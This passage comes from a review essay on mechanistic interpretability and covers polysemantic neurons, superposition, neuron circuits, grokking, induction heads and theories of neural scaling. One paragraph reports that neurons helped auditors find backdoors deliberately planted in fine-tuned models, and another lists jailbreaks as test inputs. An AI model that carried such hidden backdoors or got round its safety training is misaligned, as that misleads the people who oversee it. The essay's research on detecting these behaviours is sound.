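which is linear in the activations, and all the nonlinearity is in how the activations depend on x. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" for this reason. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, this sum is exact.

### Why researchers turned to learned dictionaries

The best-known argument against interpreting networks through individual neurons comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. They make connections hard to interpret, because a weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

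Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to be spread over neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers suggested that this lets the network use fewer neurons, and they named it superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* later modeled it mathematically.

Early measurements on language models were also discouraging. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median rating was 0. OpenAI researchers found that same year that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure.

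Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses feature superposition, though. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one possible explanation. For example, a layer with two gated neurons could store two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but there would be no superposition because the features are perpendicular and don't outnumber the neurons.

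A model could also pack features tightly in the residual stream but not in its neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this in well-trained models near full capacity. One reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons add their outputs to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains.

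### Circuits with a few hundred neurons

If the neuron axes matter, circuits made of neurons should be smaller than circuits made of arbitrary coordinates. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like" with the right verb form, in this case "does" rather than "do". They ranked components by how much each affected the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average values.

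Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of MLP layer outputs. Arora and colleagues think the privileged basis explains the difference. Earlier comparisons used the outputs, which may have made neurons look worse than they were.

Neurons still did slightly worse than sparse autoencoders until Arora and colleagues changed how they ranked the neurons. The new method freezes the gates, attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for one input, much as attribution graphs do. About 200 neurons were then enough to preserve almost all of the difference between the verbs, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed almost all of it. Arora and colleagues ran these tests on the original model, so freezing affected only which neurons they chose.

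They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from the 257 that strongly influenced the answer, and sorted the 23 into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron's activation could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

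A small circuit can still be hard to read. Even for verb agreement, preserving just over 80% of the effect took about 100,000 connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata made the strongest version of the case for neurons in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for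 models with up to trillions of parameters.

According to the essay, these percentages depend on researchers' judgement about what counts as one thing and how many weak activations to include. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a researcher could count these responses as one thing or several.

Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing gradually starts detecting related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history during training shows how these patterns are connected, but someone who saw only the trained network might think it combined unrelated ones.

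Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. After changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the main reason neurons are hard to read, one would expect neurons in the smaller networks to combine unrelated things instead.

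The two famous examples from InceptionV1 are also in dispute. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car, and knows of no second published circuit of that kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. *Zoom In* had explicitly ruled out a shared feature. Almost any two groups of images have something in common, so an explanation like this must be tested on whether it predicts the neuron's response to new images.

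*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, the principal components of the activations over a data set gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's claims about modern architectures, but it shows that a privileged basis isn't always the most readable one.

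*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron does is only a small part of knowing how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer.

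### Testing what neurons do

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the essay's claims in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Zeroing all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

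Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, but the weak activations may matter more than the small percentage makes it seem, because a small change in loss can correspond to a large change in model size. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has a loss of 2.13. A model with only about 4 billion parameters trained on the same data has a loss 2.9% higher. The constants for Qwen would be different.

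They then examined how each neuron interacts with others, and found that most have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and other tests checked whether the descriptions were useful:

- A model that saw only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
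- Text written from the descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most demanding because it requires the right activation for each token. The first is easier because random text is usually unrelated to a neuron's topic. The descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

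Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about the Gospel writer John and also to text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

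They read neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It averages the Jacobians from a layer to later parts of the model over many token positions, then uses the resulting matrix to translate a vector into the words it promotes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 notes that very noisy gradients from some positions can corrupt this average, so some readings may be wrong.

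Researchers had also moved away from neurons because representations seemed to change from layer to layer and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

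Knowing what a neuron does to the output isn't enough to predict when it will be active. The "John" neuron always promotes or suppresses the same word, but predicting its activity still requires a list of the contexts that activate it, which may be long.

### A smaller share but a larger number

The loss figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model, so they can't show what happens as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

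In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both trends appeared in all four families of dense models (those without experts):

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
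|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The large differences between families are partly due to the different ranges of model size they cover.

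As models grow, an explanation of one token can leave out a larger share of the neurons, but the number it must cover still rises. Nobody can read even 14,000 neurons for each token. The work grows faster if researchers also need to know how the neurons interact, because the number of possible pairs rises about 400-fold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. AI agents can describe the neurons, but a person or another AI system still has to combine the descriptions into an explanation.

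Single neurons could therefore become easier to read while whole models become harder to read. This would fit Cammarata's image networks, in which larger versions had more specific neurons. A neuron that responds to one kind of car is easier to describe than one that responds to many kinds, but a larger network has more such neurons to describe.

The fixed limit of 2.9% probably favours larger models. Some of the loss is irreducible, so as models grow, 2.9% of the total loss becomes a larger share of the reducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the constants in the Chinchilla formula and put the irreducible loss at 1.82. With their constants, 2.9% of the total is about 10% of the reducible loss (0.07 out of 0.71) for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and about 20% (0.06 out of 0.31) for one with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. If the limit were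 based on reducible loss, the number of neurons needed would probably rise faster and the share would fall more slowly.

These figures are also far above the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, mainly because the tasks differ. Their circuit only has to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb, while the neurons in inneratom-ai's test have to preserve the model's predictions for ordinary text. The number of neurons needed for one narrow behaviour might grow much more slowly with model size, but neither study measured this.

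In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues did not alter the one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, though 12% are enough if all the active neurons are ranked together. The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, since each expert receives only some of the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This check didn't cover the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

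None of this directly tests whether the neurons are readable, because a network could use only a few neurons and those could still be meaningless. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% claim. For now, the evidence that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons is much stronger than the evidence that those neurons are easier to describe.

### Readability on unusual inputs

Most of these results are averages over ordinary text, and an average can hide large failures. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 and the whole 2.9% increase comes from 1% of the tokens. The loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, so the model's probability for the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330.

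testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that such cases matter most, because a major purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. The post asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests testing the methods on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), tokens that cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt. Neither this post nor inneratom-ai's has a reply from Goodfire in its comments.

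Shone and Dunlap's work on safety provides some relevant evidence, although they didn't design it to answer this objection. They took fine-tuned models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and compared their neurons with those of the original models. Neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

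## What interpretability has explained about the effects of scale

To explain why a larger or longer-trained model performs better, researchers have to connect a change inside the network to a change in its performance, which they can't do by describing one finished model. They have made this connection in a few cases, mostly in small models and mostly after the fact. A harder test is whether they could have used an explanation to predict something about a larger model before anyone trained it.

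### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation is of a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

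The trained network places each number on several circles, much as larger models place weekdays on a single circle. On one of the network's circles, adding 1 means turning by 14/113 of a full circle, or 44.6 degrees. The number 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. These angles add up to 210.3 degrees, the position of 37.

The network stores sines and cosines instead of angles. If w is the angle of one step, it combines products of those for wa and wb into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), the same step that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for larger models. It then scores each possible answer c by

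cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

One circle separates some answers poorly. The correct answer, 37, scores 1, but 45, at 207.1 degrees, scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, whose steps are 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only 1.4.

The attention and MLP layers compute the products, which are nonlinear. The scoring is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c. Nanda and colleagues found that the matrix from neurons to scores has about ten important directions, two for each circle. When they kept only these ten directions in the neurons' activations, the loss fell by half. When they removed these directions instead, the network did worse than guessing.

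### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it existed at each stage of training. Their restricted loss is the error when only the five circles contribute to the output, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Their excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when the circles' contribution is removed. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circles.

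| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

So the algorithm is largely in place before accuracy jumps. The jump comes when weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, removes the memorised answers that are no longer needed. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, these networks did not grok. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar build-up in networks trained on each example only once, so a hidden build-up doesn't require memorisation.

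Both measures require knowing which five circles the network will end up using, so nobody could have computed them during the original training run. Nanda and colleagues say they have no theory that predicts when the jump will happen. The explanation also applies only partly to other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different architectures and training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

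How simple a network's algorithm looks can depend on the coordinates used to analyze it. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication found that networks used all frequencies, which seemed to rule out a simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analyses using frequencies suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies.

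### Induction heads

Language models develop a copying mechanism almost as abruptly. Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An attention head in an early layer adds information about each token's predecessor, so the activations at "sat" record that it followed "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to "sat" because it followed "cat" earlier, and makes "sat" more likely as the next word. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training.

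*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. It measured how much a model benefits from context as its loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss briefly fell faster. The final difference was about the same for models of many sizes, but models with one layer, which cannot chain two heads, never reached it. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting repeated names such as "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

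These changes could coincide without one causing the others, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They altered the architecture so that a single layer could match a token by the one before it. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit of context. For large models they had only correlations, sometimes from just 15 training snapshots. They pointed out that a more general change, such as learning to chain layers together, might produce both induction heads and other ways of using context.

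Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, traced the sudden change when induction heads form to three interacting subcircuits. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a built-in copying component develop fewer induction heads (4, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters). This suggests that training produces the heads largely because copying helps predict text.

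Later work has given less support to the broader claim that induction heads account for most learning from context. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave 12 models ten worked examples of a task and tested them on a new case. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which compute a representation of the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads hurt performance badly, while removing induction heads hurt it about as little as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads remained.

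The two studies measure different abilities, which explains much of the disagreement. In all but the smallest models, induction heads still mattered more for the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used. Model size also matters. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally for learning from examples. The gap between them widened as models grew, so extrapolating from the small model would have given the wrong mechanism for the large ones.

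A mechanism can also lose importance during training. Some function-vector heads start out as induction heads. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) found that, in the language model OLMo-2-7B, the direct contribution of a set of heads that favour copying peaked after 9 billion tokens and had fallen by more than 85% by 336 billion.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the number of training tokens before induction heads appear:

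N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of text sequences in each training step and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the heads should appear after about 820 million tokens, or 390 steps. The formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters with a correlation of 0.986, and model size had no significant effect.

Engineers can apply this formula before they train a larger model, which makes it the closest of these results to an advance prediction. But Aoyama and colleagues tested it partly on existing Pythia models, and the models they trained themselves had at most 350 million parameters. They also fitted the formula by regression rather than deriving it from how the heads work. Interpretability contributed by identifying the event whose timing the formula predicts.

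In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a simplified transformer and task to derive the formation time of induction heads from their mechanism. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found in experiments that three of these account for the induction head. In this setting, the formation time grows with the square of the context length. On real text, however, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form after fewer steps when contexts are longer. Longer contexts put more tokens and more repeated pairs in each step, which the simplified setting leaves out.

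### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some abilities may seem to appear suddenly as models grow only because of how researchers measure them, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each token improves steadily from 80% to 90% to 95%, and its errors are independent, the share of answers it gets right rises from 11% to 35% to 60%.

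But the probability of a single token can also jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs, with different random starting weights, at each of five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task of repeating a list of numbers, runs of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned sooner on average, and all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

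To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took snapshots of the model from just before and just after each jump. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one and left the rest unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already do much of the remaining computation but had not learned where to attend.

A transformer showed the same effect on a task that is linear in arithmetic modulo 2, in which each of 16 output bits was the sum, modulo 2, of three input bits. The loss fell in steps as the transformer learned the task's matrix one row at a time, with each row defining one output bit. The order and timing of these steps varied with the random initialization. A deep linear network also learns in steps, but their order depends on the strengths of the modes. Biasing the transformer's attention towards the correct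 input bits made it learn the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

A larger model is therefore more likely to acquire an ability, but its size doesn't determine exactly when, so a forecast based on size alone can give only a probability for a particular run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is one attempt to forecast individual runs. Attention patterns can also help predict how a trained model will treat new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used them to infer whether each of 270 small models would judge strings of brackets by counting or by nesting. According to the paper, interpretability researchers rarely attempt such predictions.

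### Smooth loss from discrete skills

If abilities appear suddenly, the smoothness of scaling laws needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose one that rests on three assumptions:

- A model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not.
- Models learn the most frequently useful skills first.
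- The frequency of the kth most useful skill falls as k^−(1+α).

A model that has learned n skills still makes errors on inputs that require a skill it hasn't learned. Summing over the missing skills, as over the missing terms in linear regression, gives a reducible loss proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the loss also falls as N^−α. The loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill abruptly, because the loss averages over thousands of skills.

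Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small ReLU networks learned subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues' test on language models is much weaker. The loss of six Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of the skills should fall as k^−1.083. To estimate these frequencies, they grouped 10,000 tokens by whether similar parameter changes would improve the predictions. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell as about k^−1.24, but they put the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more. With ten times more parameters, the reducible loss would fall by 17% if the frequencies followed the first power law and by 42% if they followed the second.

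The loss on most individual tokens also improves at several model sizes instead of dropping once. The theory can account for this if most tokens depend on several skills, but that assumption makes the theory harder to refute. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Hidden jumps do have some independent support. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues split language-model loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that don't show up in the average.

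The theory makes a clearer prediction about data. If each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the exponent for data should be α/(1 + α), where α is the exponent for model size, so it should always be smaller than α. The Chinchilla formula has a size exponent of 0.347, so its data exponent should be 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.367. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory also usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes the Domino model, in which the exponents for size and training steps are equal.

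Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. For a larger model, researchers would have to identify the ability and make this estimate before the model had learned it.

### Smooth loss from interference

A larger model might instead do better because it stores the same features with less interference. Liu, Liu and Gore explored this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a toy model where they could control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the network stores the most frequent features and drops the rest. The loss then depends on the total frequency of the dropped features, as in the quantization model, and follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

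With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between the features' vectors. Random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the interference. In the toy model, the loss fell as about 1/m for many different distributions of feature frequency. It fell faster when the frequency of the k-th most common feature dropped more steeply than about k^−1.5.

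Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and studied the final matrix, which has one vector for each token. The squared overlaps between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After they subtracted a constant, the loss fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). In the Chinchilla models, a model with ten times as many parameters is about 2.5 times as wide. The theory therefore predicts that the size term falls by 60% for a tenfold increase in parameters, close to the 55% from the fitted formula.

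This is a better quantitative match than the quantization model has achieved, but it doesn't establish the cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the measurements support an interpretation of the final matrix but don't identify what drives the loss throughout the network. It suggests testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the feature statistics. Wider models are usually deeper too, so Liu, Liu and Gore have to assume that the loss from processing in the layers falls at a similar rate. Their theory predicts an exponent that barely depends on the data, so it doesn't explain why the size exponent in Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments halved between bigram text and real text.

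The two theories differ on what a larger model gains. In the quantization model it gains new skills, while in the interference model it represents the same features more accurately. They also predict different exponents. The frequency of the k-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/k. If feature frequencies followed the same pattern, a model that dropped rare features would have an exponent near zero, while one with strong superposition would still have an exponent of about 1 for width.

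Both papers analysed Pythia models but matched their theories to very different exponents. If width m grows with parameter count N as in Chinchilla, m^−0.91 corresponds to about N^−0.36, whereas Michaud and colleagues fitted N^−0.083. Much of this gap probably comes from whether the fit includes a constant for irreducible loss. Agreement with one fitted exponent is therefore weak evidence for either theory. Both mechanisms could also operate at once, with interference limiting how well a model represents tokens and missing skills limiting what its layers compute.

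Both theories explained scaling curves that researchers had already measured. Developers have mainly added depth to models beyond 70 billion parameters, so Liu, Liu and Gore also expect processing in the layers to become the main limit at that scale, but they can't say how fast the loss will then fall.

Extrapolating a curve requires no theory of this kind. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) estimated the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11 from fits to small models. An error that small can still correspond to a large difference in parameter count.

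### Detecting stages with singular learning theory

The measures for modular addition required someone to work out the algorithm first. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a way to detect changes without knowing the mechanism. It measures how much freedom the parameters have to move without raising the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly as ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Three examples with two parameters show what it captures:

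| Loss near the minimum | V(ε) is proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | ε | 1 |
| w₁² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that the learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters in ordinary statistical models. This rule does not hold for neural networks, where many parameter changes can leave the function unchanged. The matrix of second derivatives, the usual tool from linear algebra, captures this only partly, because it gives zero curvature both for a loss of w₁⁴ at its minimum and for a direction in which the loss doesn't change at all.

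The theory also suggests why learning might happen in stages. With n training examples, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the smallest value of roughly nL + λ ln n, where L is the solution's loss. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.5 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has L = 0.4 and λ = 50. Bayesian inference favours the simple one until n reaches about 3,200, and the complex one after that. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, however, and it is still unclear how the stages of the two are related.

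*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked λ in a language model with 3 million parameters and only two attention layers. Researchers estimate λ from how much the loss typically rises under small random changes to the parameters, as *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) explains. Plateaus in the estimate divided training into five stages. The model learned which token tends to follow which in the first stage and common longer phrases in the second. It formed the two parts of the induction circuit in the third and fourth. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth.

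The heads that later formed the induction circuit began working together in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed it. Hoogland and colleagues discovered this by examining the heads, not from λ alone, and they haven't established that changes in λ cause the changes in structure. λ also fell during the third stage, whereas theories of stagewise learning, including the one for deep linear networks, describe a progression towards more complex solutions. So far the method has detected transitions in small models during training but hasn't predicted those of a larger model.

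### A proposal to borrow renormalisation from physics

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to decide which details they can ignore. "Scale" here means the resolution of a description, not the size of a model. A standard example is a chain of small magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. Averaging over every second magnet leaves a shorter chain of the same kind, but with a weaker correlation between neighbours. A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.25, then to about 0.06 when the step is repeated, and after enough steps the remaining magnets hardly affect one another.

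Each such step is usually a nonlinear map from one set of interaction strengths to another, but near a fixed point physicists can approximate it by its Jacobian. Modes with strength above 1 grow at each step, so a coarse description must keep them, while modes with strength below 1 fade and can be dropped. Greenspan and colleagues want a similar procedure for networks, one that would group fine features into coarser ones and limit how much the discarded detail could affect the output. This could eventually help with worst-case bounds, which the other approaches here do not address.

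The evidence Greenspan and colleagues describe is mainly suggestive. Diffusion image generators settle the overall composition before fine textures. Larger sparse autoencoders can split a general "scientist" feature into features for Einstein, Turing and others. Gaps in the spectra of kernels suggest that networks treat some directions as noise. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict physical sense, and they consider the choice of a notion of scale an open problem. They don't think width or the amount of data qualifies, though a language model might have several natural scales, such as the length of text over which a feature stays constant.

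The link to larger models would come from universality, the finding that physical systems with different details can behave identically when viewed coarsely. If small and large networks shared a coarse description, researchers could study the small one and know which conclusions carry over to the large one. Greenspan and colleagues list the extent of universality in networks as one of the questions their programme has to answer.

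## Limits on explaining and proving what a network does

A matrix whose strengths all differ has only one set of modes, apart from their signs, and a standard algorithm finds them quickly. By contrast, several different explanations can fit the same neural network, and no standard algorithm finds them quickly. Checking one against every possible input can take an impractical amount of computation.

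### When a network implements an algorithm

Researchers often say that a network implements an algorithm, such as adding numbers by rotating around circles. The theory of causal abstraction makes such claims precise. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations always affects the output in the same way as making the corresponding change to the variables.

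For example, in a task from experiments with children and chimpanzees, the experimenter shows two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation between the objects is the same in both pairs. The answer is yes if both pairs match, as with two diamonds and two smiling faces, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, sets B₂ the same way for the second pair, and answers yes if B₁ = B₂.

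Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so the algorithm's answer is no. Replacing B₂ with its value from another input, whose second pair does match, changes the answer to yes. To test a network, researchers run it on both inputs, copy the activations that supposedly store B₂ from the second run into the first, and check whether the network's answer changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy, is the share of these swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

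*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small ReLU network in which the variables are easy to find. Two of its neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are equal only if x₁ = x₂, so together they store B₁. Variables are usually harder to find in trained networks. In one trained on the pairs task, researchers found no group of neurons that stored B₁ or B₂, but found both variables after rotating the activation space.

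In general, researchers choose an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They apply φ to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, apply φ⁻¹ and let the network continue. The result of this test depends heavily on which functions they allow as φ.

### With a free choice of mapping, everything matches

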